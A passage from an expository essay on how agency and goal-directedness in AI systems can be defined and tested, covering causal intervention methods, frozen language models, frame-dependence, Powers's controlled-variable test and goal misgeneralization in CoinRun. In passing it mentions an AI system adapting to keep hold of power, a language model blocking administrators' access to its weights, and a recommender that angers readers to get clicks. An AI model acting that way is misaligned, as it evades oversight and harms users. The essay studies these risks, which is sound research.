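This fits the definition, because natural selection produces different reflexes in different environments. But it also produces different fur and kidneys, so the reply doesn't help much in deciding which parts of an animal have a policy. It also doesn't address Carey's question about the ant's belief, which concerns what the ant represents now, not what happened to its ancestors.

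Everitt seems to have seen this, because he went on to suggest a narrower category of "proper agents", which would be "agentic in themselves" rather than getting their agency from evolution, design or training. He thought an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify but a human would, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He called these thoughts "half-developed".

In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Everitt and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. Someone who feels cold can adapt within a minute by fetching a coat, while a species may need many generations to adapt by evolving thicker fur. They borrow Dennett's classification, in which Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning, and Gregorian agents by learning from others. They also suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts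 and how well it does afterwards.

On this view, it would make sense to report the timescale of adaptation along with the verdict. The thermostat adapts when a company designs a new model, the reinforcement-learning policy when someone retrains it, and the shopkeeper by the end of the day. MacDermott and colleagues think that language models probably belong with the Gregorian agents, because they learn from people's writing during training and "can be taught some things in the prompt". Under Everitt's idea of a proper agent, these two reasons would count separately, because training is part of how the model came to exist, while a prompt reaches a model that is already finished.

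### Telling a frozen model that the world has changed

Suppose the owner of the mug shop puts a frozen language model in charge of prices. Each week, the prompt tells it what a mug costs and how customers respond to the two possible prices, and it has instructions to make as much profit as it can. As before, the old customers buy 100 mugs at £10 or 120 at £8, and the new, more price-sensitive ones buy 60 or 110. If the model always picks the more profitable price, it behaves as follows:

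| Cost of a mug | Price with the old customers | Price with the new customers |
|---|---|---|
| £4 | £10 | £8 |
| £5 | £10 | £8 |
| £6 | £10 | £10 |

The model's parameters stay the same, so it computes one fixed function, f(change, observation). Here the change is the news about the customers and the observation is the cost. At a cost of £4, f gives £10 for the old customers and £8 for the new ones.

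We could treat the whole table as the model's decision rule. The news about customers is then another observation, like the cost of a mug, and the rule never changes. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the model has not adapted its policy, so it is no more an agent than the thermostat. We could instead treat each column as a decision rule, because each one maps a cost to a price. When the customers change, the model switches from charging £10 whatever the cost to charging £8 unless mugs cost £6, which is the kind of response the procedure looks for. Whether the model counts as an agent therefore depends on which description we choose, even though the model and its behaviour are the same under both.

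Neither description works in every case. If every piece of news is another input, then a person is one fixed function of everything that has ever happened to them. Nobody would ever adapt, and Everitt's clearest case of a proper agent would no longer count as one. But if any input can select a new rule, some very simple devices adapt. Many thermostats have a switch marked "heat" and "cool", and each setting gives a different rule for turning temperatures into actions. After the heater is rewired, someone can flip the switch, and the thermostat will then act correctly for the new wiring.

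The language model differs from this thermostat mainly in how many changes it can handle. An engineer had to foresee that the equipment might cool instead of heat and build in a second rule, but nobody had to prepare the model for a shop whose sales at £10 fall to 60. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring which changes a system adapts to. This can capture the difference even if we can't agree on what counts as a rule.

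### Prompts as changes to the weights

The model's weights stay the same whatever the prompt contains, but this looks like weak evidence that the rule stays the same too. *Learning without training*, a 2025 mathematical paper on transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models), shows that running part of a transformer with a prompt gives exactly the same output as running it without the prompt and with slightly different weights.

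The part in question is a transformer block. It contains an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier in the text, followed by a feedforward layer, which multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights W. Let z be the list of numbers that the feedforward layer receives without the prompt, and z_C the list it receives with the prompt. The layer then computes W·z_C. To get the same result from z alone, we can add this to the weights:

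ΔW = W(z_C − z)zᵀ / ‖z‖²

When the new weights multiply z, the factor zᵀz cancels with ‖z‖², leaving Wz + W(z_C − z), which is W·z_C. To use single numbers instead of lists, suppose the weight is 2 and the prompt changes the input from 3 to 6. The layer produces 2 × 6 = 12. Without the prompt, a weight of 4 would also produce 12, because 4 × 3 = 12. The computer never makes this change to the weights. *Learning without training* calls the calculation with changed weights a different computation "never performed on the hardware", but the outputs are identical.

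*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to any position in the text and to more realistic blocks. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove it for whole networks of the kind now in use and test it on two small versions of Google's Gemma 3. They asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. When they removed the prompt and changed the weights to compensate, the model gave almost exactly the same probabilities for each next word or word fragment.

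Anyone who argues that the rule can't have changed because the weights didn't has to explain why an equivalent model, whose weights did change, should be judged differently. The equivalence doesn't show that the rule changed, either. Goldwaser and colleagues had to compute new weights for every word or fragment the model produced, which isn't what people usually mean by adopting a new policy. They point to related work by Mazzawi and colleagues that combines these temporary changes into one reusable change, which would be closer to a new decision rule.

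The equivalence also has nothing to do with goals, since it would hold for a prompt that the model misunderstood or one that made it charge £1 for every mug. To find out whether the model is seeking profit, a tester has to make changes with predictable consequences. If it is, news of a large enough fall in sales at £10 should make it lower the price to £8, but news of a small fall should not. And if the prompt says that the shop will receive a fixed £500 a week whatever it charges, news about customers should stop affecting the price.

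### The same mouse drawn two ways

MacDermott and colleagues raise a version of this problem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, without mentioning prompts. In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse sees where it is and walks towards it. An ordinary causal model has variables for where the cheese is, which way the mouse goes, and whether it gets the cheese, but no mechanism variables, so Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds no agent.

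But the location of the cheese also determines how the mouse's movement affects its chance of eating. A modeller could therefore treat the location as the mechanism variable for getting the cheese, and the mouse's response to it as a change in its decision rule, in which case the algorithm finds an agent. MacDermott and colleagues object that the two causal models are essentially the same, and that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. They avoid the problem by measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour, which doesn't require labelling mechanisms.

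The location of the cheese has the same ambiguous role as the news about the customers. In both cases, the modeller decides whether the system is observing something new or adopting a new rule, and the algorithm takes that decision as given.

Kenton and colleagues offer a partial answer in the appendix that Everitt recommended to Carey. Their example is a bandit algorithm, a program that works like a gambler choosing between slot machines. Suppose machine A pays out on 80% of plays and machine B on 20%. The program records its winnings and, after trying both machines for a while, mostly plays A. If the tester had swapped the payout rates before the program started, it would mostly have played B.

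Kenton and colleagues build a causal model of this in steps:

1. They draw two rounds, each with a choice and a reward, and give each choice and each reward its own mechanism variable. The policy in round two depends on what the program chose and won in round one.
2. They remove the choice and reward of round one from the diagram. The payout rule used to affect the later policy by way of the first reward, and this indirect route now becomes a direct arrow from the payout rule to the policy.
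3. They merge the two payout rules into one variable and the two policies into another. To intervene on a merged variable, the tester sets it in both rounds. To observe it, the tester looks at round two.

The resulting graph has one choice, one reward, and a terminal edge from the payout rule to the policy, so the algorithm identifies the choice as a decision and the reward as a utility. The mechanisms are whatever carries over between rounds.

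This example is especially useful because the bandit program's code never changes. What the program has learned still counts as a change of policy under Kenton and colleagues' construction, although a sceptic could say that it has followed one rule all along, since its next choice is a fixed function of its record. A frozen language model with past results in its prompt is in much the same position.

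Suppose the model runs the mug shop for a year, with a record of past weeks in the prompt instead of the reports about customers. The cost, price, sales and profit belong to a particular week, so they are object-level variables. The customers' sensitivity to price and the model's way of turning a cost into a price both persist from week to week. If the customers' sensitivity changes permanently and the model moves from the left-hand column of the table to the right-hand one as sales come in, its policy has adapted. If mugs cost £6 one week, the model has only made an observation. We no longer have to choose between the two descriptions of f, because one applies to lasting changes and the other to temporary ones.

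Repeated play also settles whether the mouse that can see the cheese adapts. If the cheese moves at random in every round, the mouse can observe its location and follow it without changing its rule. The tester has to make a lasting change, such as making the floor so slippery that the mouse always slides the wrong way. The mouse has changed its rule if it learns to aim away from the cheese instead of continuing to walk towards it.

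The tester still has to decide what counts as a round. If a round is a week at the shop, the model's record carries over and its policy can adapt. If a round is a whole conversation and the model starts each one with an empty prompt, nothing it learned carries over, and only retraining can change its policy. The model can therefore be an agent within a conversation but not across conversations.

### Purposes of one's own

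The owner's instruction to make as much profit as possible is in the same prompt as the facts about the shop. If she told the model to sell as many mugs as possible instead, it would charge £8 whatever the customers were like. A model like this can adapt to new circumstances without retraining, which Everitt wanted from a proper agent, but it pursues a goal that someone else typed in.

In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) thinks this distinction matters a great deal. He accepts that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but holds that these are externally imposed, whereas living agents have purposes of their own. He says the purposes of current AI systems are imposed even when the systems start pursuing goals nobody intended. He doesn't think a system has to be biological to have its own purposes, and he sees "tiny hints"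 that AI could develop in that direction.

Shea and Everitt both separate what a system has of its own from what it gets from elsewhere, but they draw the line in different places. Everitt doubted that an ant was fully an agent, because it relies so heavily on what evolution gave it. Shea holds that only living things have purposes of their own so far, which groups the ant with people. The language model in the mug shop adapts readily but has a borrowed purpose, so it does better by Everitt's criterion than by Shea's.

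Anyone who defends Shea's distinction has to explain why natural selection doesn't impose purposes on an ant the way engineers impose them on a thermostat. Shea answers that purposes in nature arise together with goal-directed behaviour, in a way that has no counterpart in today's AI. Everitt's reply to Carey treats the two cases as alike.

An interventional test can't show whether a system's purpose is its own. A shopkeeper who wants money and a language model instructed to make money may both switch to a price of £8 when the customers change, and the tester would record the same response. Shea's distinction may well matter for whether we owe anything to AI systems. It matters less for Carlsmith's worry, because a system that adapts to keep its hold on power is hard to stop whether or not the purpose is its own.

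## How the choice of variables changes the verdict

Researchers must choose which variables to include before they can run the experiments in *Discovering Agents*. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this choice affects which variables are identified as decisions and which as goals, and give a thermometer as an example.

### A thermometer and its blueprint

The example has three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer that a workshop builds from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. One modeller includes all three. If customers switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the designer will draw a different scale. If the workshop starts reading blueprint measurements as inches instead of centimetres, the designer will change the numbers. But the designer responds to the workshop's habits only because they affect the readings, and would stop responding if readings came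 out right or wrong at random. The procedure therefore labels the blueprint a decision, the thermometer a chance variable and the correctness of its reading a utility.

Another modeller leaves out the blueprint. In this model, a switch to Fahrenheit leads directly to a different thermometer, so the thermometer becomes the decision. A third modeller keeps the blueprint but leaves out the correct reading. The thermometer then has no effects in the model to cut, so the blueprint's response to the workshop's habits counts as a terminal edge.

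| Variables included | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

In general, if the model omits what an agent really wants, the procedure labels the direct causes of that missing variable as utilities. If the model omits the real decision, the procedure labels that decision's direct effects as decisions.

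Kenton and colleagues find all three results reasonable and say they don't contradict one another. The thermometer's mechanism variable describes how the workshop turns a blueprint into a thermometer if the model includes the blueprint, and which thermometers get made if it doesn't. This seems right, but the model without a blueprint is easy to misread. It shows that someone chose which thermometer to make, as with the thermostat and its designers, not that the thermometer chooses anything.

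Leaving out a goal can mislead a tester more seriously. Suppose the tester records the profit-seeking mug shop's takings instead of its profit. Each mug costs the shop £4. When customers become more price-sensitive, the shop drops its price from £10 to £8, which brings in £880 a week instead of £600. Takings therefore look like the goal. The mistake shows up only if the cost per mug rises to £6. Profit is then £240 at £10 and £220 at £8, so the shop goes back to £10 and gives up £280 in takings.

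### One agent or two

Many reinforcement-learning systems have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues model the actor's goal as choosing the action the critic scores highest, and the critic's goal as making its scores match the actual rewards.

Suppose such a system picks articles for a news site and gets a reward whenever a reader clicks. A calm article makes 20% of readers angry and a provocative one makes 70% angry. Angry readers click half the time and other readers 10% of the time. A well-trained critic will score the calm article at 0.18 and the provocative one at 0.38, and the actor will pick the provocative one. If readers later get used to provocation, so that the provocative article angers only 10% of them, its score drops to 0.14 and the actor switches to the calm one.

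The actor switches only because the critic's scores changed. When Algorithm 1 tests whether the actor responds directly to a change in the readers, it holds the critic's scores fixed, and the actor keeps picking the provocative article. The algorithm therefore finds two agents, and neither has clicks as its goal.

A coarser model might include only the article, the reader's mood and the click. The choice of article now responds directly to how articles affect readers, so the procedure identifies one agent that influences the reader's mood to get clicks. Kenton and colleagues consider this an accurate but less detailed description of the same system.

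They also discuss a diagram that looks reasonable but is wrong, which they trace to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It has the same variables as the detailed model, but it marks only the critic as an agent and treats the actor's choice as chance. In this diagram, the critic's scores have no effect on what readers see. The standard way of reading incentives from such diagrams would wrongly imply that the system isn't trying to influence readers or their clicks. The experiments would expose the error, because the actor's decision rule has an incoming terminal edge.

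The one-agent and two-agent models can both be right because they describe different sets of variables. Christiano's diagram describes the same variables as the two-agent model, but incorrectly.

Kenton and colleagues suggested that the coarser model was accurate without showing why. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond prove it in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully represents a detailed one. The modeller specifies how to translate values and interventions from the detailed model into the simple one. The simple model is faithful if making the translated intervention in it always gives the same result as intervening in the detailed model and translating the outcome. In the news example, the simple model's single agent picks the article with the higher chance of a click. In the detailed model, the critic calculates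 the same two chances and the actor picks the article with the higher one, so the models agree however the tester changes the readers. The proof assumes that the critic scores perfectly, but a real critic may not.

### Agents relative to a goal and a standard of rationality

Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent relative to a utility function and a rationality relation, both of which the modeller has to name. The utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The rationality relation lists the decision rules that a rational system with that utility function could adopt in each situation. Their main example of such a relation is best response, which lists the rules that give the highest expected utility when everything else stays fixed. A mechanism variable is an agent, relative to these choices, if its actual response is on the list in every situation.

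Without a restriction on utility functions, every mechanism variable counts as an agent. We could say that the rock in the pipe gets the same utility from every outcome, so whatever it does is a best response. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that this description makes no false predictions, but only because it makes no real predictions. They therefore define a "non-trivial" agent, which must also behave differently in at least two situations.

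This excludes the rock but not every empty case. The laboratory floor in the earlier example gets icier, because of a wiring fault, whenever the tester raises the odds of cheese on the right. It behaves differently in different situations, and if its utility function is constant, every response is a best response. Under a literal reading of the definition, the floor is therefore a non-trivial agent. A tester who uses this definition also needs to rule out constant utility functions.

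The standard of rationality can also change the verdict, especially for groups. Kenton and colleagues' procedure wrongly merged a human and a robot into one agent because they had the same goal. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a shared goal isn't always enough to make two agents act as one. Their example amounts to two friends choosing where to meet. Meeting at the new café is worth 2 to each of them, meeting at the old one is worth 1, and missing each other is worth nothing. A single agent in charge of both would always choose the new café. But if each friend plays a best response to what they expect the other to do, they can get stuck at the old café, because neither gains by going to the new one alone. The pair is therefore not a collective agent by that standard. It does qualify if each friend assumes the other will adapt, because both then go to the new café.

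Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to predict the results by treating each country as one agent with its own preferences. When countries adopted the median vote, the network's errors were 88.6% smaller than those of a baseline that always predicted the original pollution levels. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the errors were 9.3% larger than the baseline's. Each country still did what one citizen wanted in any given draw, but that citizen differed from draw to draw, so the country had no stable preferences for the network to learn.

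A voting scheme that uses payments to make people report their preferences honestly did best, with errors 95% smaller. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had chosen equations that guarantee that a country acts as a single agent under this scheme but don't guarantee this under the median vote.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a variable in a coarser model can't be a non-trivial agent if none of the detailed mechanisms beneath it responds to anything. For example, describing a heap of unresponsive rocks as a whole can't make the heap an agent. The proof requires that every intervention in the coarser model corresponds to one in the detailed model, and that the translation between the models keeps different inputs to the variable distinct.

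### Four properties that depend on a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system's agency can be measured only relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of prior choices about how to describe the system. The paper splits a definition of agency from Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) into four properties that a system needs to be an agent, and argues that each depends on such a choice.

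To be an agent, a system must first be an individual, with a boundary between it and its surroundings. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which might count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. In a learning program, the boundary could enclose a whole neural network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers, and the best policy can depend on where the boundary goes. Even a clear boundary may not show which side the agent is on. In the formal definitions of *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), swapping actions with observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

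We could object that someone who draws a different boundary is asking about a different system. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone.

A system must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball doesn't. For this condition, Abel and colleagues rely on *Discovering Agents*, where the answer depends on which causal variables the modeller includes, as with the thermometer.

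The system must also have a goal, but we can invent a goal for anything, as with Dennett's lectern. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has the goal of doing that. To rule out such goals, we need a principle, such as preferring simple explanations or asking, as Dennett does, whether the goal helps us predict anything.

Finally, the system must adapt, which raises the same problem as the frozen language model in the mug shop. A fixed policy adapts if any change in output counts as adaptation, but on a stricter view it never adapts.

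Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on a frame because all four properties of agency do. They describe this as a philosophical argument, without a formal proof, and leave open how to choose a frame.

The conclusion is slightly stronger than the premises allow. For many systems, whether each property holds may depend on the frame. But an agent needs all four properties, and a loose rock, for example, probably lacks at least one of them in every frame that anyone would seriously propose.

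Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. A regulator studying how a news site affects its readers has a good reason to include the readers' moods among the variables.

### This cheese or any cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a related problem about goals. Even if we agree that a mouse wants cheese, we can still ask whether it wants this piece or any piece, whether it has to eat the cheese now or would be happy to claim it and eat it later, and whether it really just wants to stop being hungry. We can describe a goal as a list of conditions on the world, and we can always add another condition. The mouse's behaviour may fit the longer list just as well as the shorter one.

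This is one of their reasons for concluding that goal-directedness isn't objective, and that a measurement shows only how a system relates to the framework used to model it. They are still open to using such measures as practical tools, as long as researchers are explicit about their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

Experiments could answer many of the questions about what the mouse wants. A tester could put the original piece of cheese at the end of a corridor and a fresh piece halfway along. A mouse that just wants cheese should stop at the fresh piece, while one that wants the original should walk past it. To find out whether the mouse insists on eating now, the tester could let it choose between a crumb immediately and a whole piece after an hour.

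Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's rewards from its behaviour. In any one environment, infinitely many sets of rewards may fit what the agent does. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) prove that if an experimenter can freely choose how actions lead from one state to another, a small number of experiments will identify the rewards as fully as is theoretically possible.

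Some ambiguity always remains, but most of it is harmless. An agent that gets rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states will behave exactly as it would for rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard these as the same incentives in different units. Experiments also can't rule out the empty utility function, which gives the same reward everywhere, because an agent with that function might do anything, including exactly what the mouse does.

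Singh also co-wrote *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, which cites his later work for the point that behaviour does not determine rewards "without intervention", which an interventional test supplies.

Rajcic and Søgaard's argument still has some force, because Amin and Singh assume a fixed list of states. If the list has only one entry for "cheese", the experiments can't show whether the mouse cares which piece it gets. We can always divide the states more finely, so no series of experiments will specify a goal completely. Testers rarely need a complete specification, though. Rajcic and Søgaard's AI example is a language model that blocks administrators' access to its weights. Someone worried about this needs to know which realistic situations would lead the model to do it, and can stop refining the goal once further distinctions no longer affect the answer.

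A more practical difficulty is that the theory relies on strong assumptions about the agent. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), these include that the agent always acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. The tester also has to know what the agent believes, because a mouse that walks past fresh cheese may want the original piece or may think the fresh one is poisoned. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that we can guess the basic drives of animals, such as feeding and fleeing, but are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of language models. It adds that when several combinations of goals and beliefs predict the same behaviour, there may be no fact about which one the system has.

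### Verdicts that can be wrong

A verdict that depends on a description can still be false. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 miles an hour relative to the track, and we could get either figure wrong. Similarly, a tester might use the three variables of the mouse on the ice and suppose that the mouse wants cheese. The tester must then predict that the mouse will go left once it learns that the cheese has moved there. If the mouse keeps going right, the tester was wrong.

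*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) shows how such a check could work formally. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't observe everything that matters. The modeller describes a physical system and chooses a POMDP, and can then in principle check whether the system behaves as though it had beliefs about the hidden facts and acted optimally on them. The result depends on the system as well as on the modeller's choice of problem.

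Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that a measurement of goal-directedness depends on the framework. But their argument doesn't show that a measurement can't be right or wrong once the framework is fixed, which "not objective" could also suggest.

The greater danger is that a tester will adjust the framework after seeing the result. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with an imagined conversation. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She asks Omar to set B to 5 and predicts that A will not change. He does, but A changes too. Sofia objects that he must have interfered with A, and she accepts the experiment only when he finds a way to set B that leaves A alone. The paper proves that under a rule like Sofia's, every causal model that fits the original observations will pass, so no experiment could show that such a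 model is wrong.

A tester looking for agency could easily make the same mistake, because the system has to know about a change before it can respond. If the cheese moves and the mouse keeps going right, the tester can always say the mouse hadn't noticed. That may be true, but the tester needs a way to check that doesn't depend on the mouse going left, such as deciding beforehand how many rounds the mouse gets to learn.

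The tester should therefore settle the description before the experiment begins. For the frozen language model that sets prices in the mug shop, this means writing down:

- what the system includes, such as the model, its prompt and its sales record, but not the engineers who might retrain it
- which variables to record, which of them are mechanisms, and how long a round lasts
- which goals to compare, such as profit, takings and the number of mugs sold, and how close to the best price the model has to get
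- how the model will learn about each change, and how to check that it has taken the news in
- what price each goal predicts in each situation, and which results would count against it.

Kenton and colleagues add practical advice about variables. The tester should know exactly how to measure and change each one, including its mechanism. Each variable's possible values should cover every outcome without overlapping. No value of one variable should rule out a value of another by logic alone. For example, a model of the shop shouldn't include both the price and whether the price is above £9, because nobody could set the price to £8 and keep it above £9.

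They also warn that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure finds an agent at all. Someone who studied only the detailed model of the news site would find an actor that follows scores and a critic that predicts clicks, and could miss that together they make readers angry to get more clicks. For this reason, it helps to repeat the analysis with a coarser set of variables and report both results.

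## Testing whether a goal persists when the circumstances change

In Kenton and colleagues' causal procedure, the tester changes what a system's actions lead to and checks whether its decision rule changes. In a goal-persistence test, the tester guesses the system's goal, leaves that goal in place, and alters routes, obstacles or misleading cues to see whether the system still reaches the same outcome by other means. This second test needs no retraining, so it works on a frozen system.

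### Romeo and the iron filings

The psychologist William James illustrated this idea in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) by comparing iron filings with Romeo. The filings fly towards a magnet, and Romeo moves towards Juliet in just as straight a line if nothing is in the way. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card forever instead of going round it. If a wall separates the lovers, Romeo soon climbs it or finds another way to Juliet. James writes that with Romeo "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely".

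He makes the same comparison between air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising through water get stuck under an upturned jar, although moving a short way down to the rim would free them. A frog under the jar explores, swims down and escapes around the rim.

James took the pursuit of ends by a choice of means as his criterion for the presence of mind, but he reports experiments that raise a problem for it. If a physiologist puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the physiologist then amputates that foot, the frog often uses the left one. Either a frog's spinal cord has something like a mind, or finding another means to an end doesn't require one. Someone testing only for goal-directedness doesn't have to decide which is true. The result also bears on Carey's question about whether a spinal reflex is a decision rule, because a reflex that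 switches legs looks more like one than a reflex that always moves the same muscle.

Later writers tried to describe the pattern without mentioning minds. Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) described it as a correlation between what a system does and what its surroundings do, such that the same outcome follows in a range of circumstances. The philosopher Ernest Nagel named two marks of goal-directed behaviour, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity means that the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points, and persistence means that it makes up for disturbances along the way. Romeo shows plasticity if he uses a ladder when the gate is locked, and persistence if a servant drags him back to the street and he sets off again.

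### Powers's test for the controlled variable

To test whether a goal persists, a tester first needs to find out what the goal is. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), the control theorist William Powers argues that living things are control systems, which act to keep something they sense at a preferred level. On this view, they control their inputs, not their outputs. A driver in a gusty crosswind, for example, constantly moves the steering wheel to keep the car steady in its lane. To identify the driver's goal, a tester should look for what stays steady despite the wind.

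Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, turned this into a procedure that he called the test for the controlled variable. Slightly condensed, it goes as follows:

1. Guess which variable the system is controlling.
2. Disturb that variable in different directions and by different amounts.
3. Predict how far each disturbance would move the variable if nothing opposed it.
4. Measure how far the variable actually moves. If it moves about as far as predicted, the guess was wrong.
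5. If it moves much less, find out what is opposing the disturbances and check that it does so systematically.
6. Find out how the system senses the variable, and block that sense. The system should lose control.

*To Mix or Not To Mix?*, a paper on evaluating psychological therapies, explains that if the guess was wrong, the tester makes a new one and starts again.

Powers demonstrated the test with three cursors on a screen, each pushed left and right by its own hidden disturbance. A person chooses one cursor and tries to keep it still using a handle that moves all three at once. For two of the cursors, the position is C = D + H, where D is the disturbance and H is the position of the handle. The handle works in reverse on the third, so C = D − H.

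Suppose a tester doesn't know which cursor the person chose, and records these (invented) figures for the two cursors that follow C = D + H. Positions are distances from the centre of the screen, with negative numbers to the left.

| Handle | Disturbance to top cursor | Top cursor | Disturbance to bottom cursor | Bottom cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −11 | 10 | −1 | 20 | 9 |
| 21 | −20 | 1 | 15 | 36 |
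| −29 | 30 | 1 | −10 | −39 |
| 11 | −12 | −1 | −25 | −14 |

The top cursor was 1 unit from the centre on average, but would have been 18 units away if nobody had touched the handle. The bottom cursor averaged 24.5 units instead of 17.5, so the person's movements made it less steady. The top cursor is therefore the likely target. The tester can confirm this by covering the top cursor with a strip of cardboard, which should cause the cursor to start drifting.

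An observer who only watched could easily get this wrong. In a typical run, Powers found a correlation of about 0.1 between the handle and the controlled cursor, and about 0.995 between the handle and the disturbance (the handle mirrors it), although the person could see the cursor but not the disturbance. If the screen also showed the disturbance, a bystander would probably conclude that the person was reacting to it and that the cursor, which hardly moved, was irrelevant. *Living Control Systems*, a paper on honey bees, describes the knee-jerk reflex similarly. The tap of the doctor's hammer stretches a thigh muscle, which contracts to undo the stretch, though the leg seems to be responding to the hammer.

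The last two steps of the procedure rule out simpler explanations. Powers imagines a tester who pushes a statue that barely tilts. There may be an iron rod behind it, in which case the tester made a bad prediction. But if the base tilts to counter each push, something may be controlling the statue's position. The tester covers a nearby photocell, which turns on the floodlights but leaves the statue as steady as before. The tester then disconnects some strain gauges in the base and the statue tilts, which shows that the control system was using them.

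A thermostat passes this test, because it makes up for an open window and loses control of the temperature if someone covers its sensor. Powers's test therefore identifies more systems than Kenton and colleagues' definition, which excludes the thermostat because a thermostat can't adapt to a rewired heater. A tester could combine the two approaches by secretly reversing the handle's effect on the cursor. Most people would briefly make the cursor swing wildly before learning to push the other way.

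The tester also shouldn't assume they know what level the system prefers. Powers points out that a pilot may hold the artificial horizon above its centre mark while deliberately losing altitude. An experimenter who expected level flight would record an error, although the pilot is doing what he intends.

### Three ways to change the circumstances

Powers's cursors drift continuously, but many goals are places or objects that a system reaches once. For these, a tester can block the usual route, move the target, or separate two outcomes that have always occurred together.

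Blocking a system's usual route to a goal shows whether the system depends on that route. If the gate to Juliet's house is blocked and Romeo climbs the wall instead, he doesn't depend on the gate. However, a toy car that reverses and turns whenever it hits something may also get past the wall, so the tester needs to know how often an unguided system would succeed. Blocking the route also doesn't settle what the goal is. If Juliet is always at home, Romeo's climb doesn't show whether he wants to see her or her house.

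If Juliet goes to stay with a cousin and Romeo follows, the house wasn't the attraction. But if he doesn't follow, he may not know where she went, may be lost, or may have wanted the house all along. The tester can learn more by repeating the experiment from different starting points and checking whether his failures have a pattern.

A system that misses a moved target can still show clear signs of heading for a particular place. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with simulated paths on a 20-by-20 grid. Some paths lead reliably to the place where the target used to be. In others, the agent starts from an unfamiliar position, wanders at random, and follows a memorised route only if it happens to cross it. The researchers compared how well each set of paths fitted a goal-seeker or a device that reacts only to what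 is directly in front of it. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that the paths to the old location came from a goal-seeker, compared with about 0.07 for the wandering ones.

The best way to find out which of two outcomes a system is pursuing is to separate them. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting trials where it had to cross the red line to get there. The program had evidently learned to follow colour more than shape, although training had given it no reason to prefer either. This kind of test requires the tester to think of both possibilities beforehand. A tester who never thought of colour would have moved the yellow line around, seen the program keep finding it, and missed that the program was following colour.

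### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment of this kind uses a simple video game called CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game to test whether programs can cope with levels they haven't seen before. The character starts on the far left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin on the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin.

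In this game, the coin is always at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in new circumstances but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. The agents did badly when scored on coins, much as Powers's pilot would if scored on level flight.

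An agent may collect a few coins just because they are on its way, so collecting them doesn't show that it wanted them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, measured how often this happens with a crude baseline that moved right while jumping or ducking at random. The baseline got the coin in 55.50% of levels, while an agent trained in the usual way got it in 59.13%. Without the baseline, the trained agent's result might have suggested a moderate interest in coins. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

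It was also unclear whether the agent was instead heading for the wall at the end of each level or just moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going right.

Like the system that picked articles for the news site, the agent had an actor and a critic. The critic gave its highest scores to positions just before the wall, and its scores did not change noticeably when a coin was present. The actor and critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. A tester who read only the critic's scores would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

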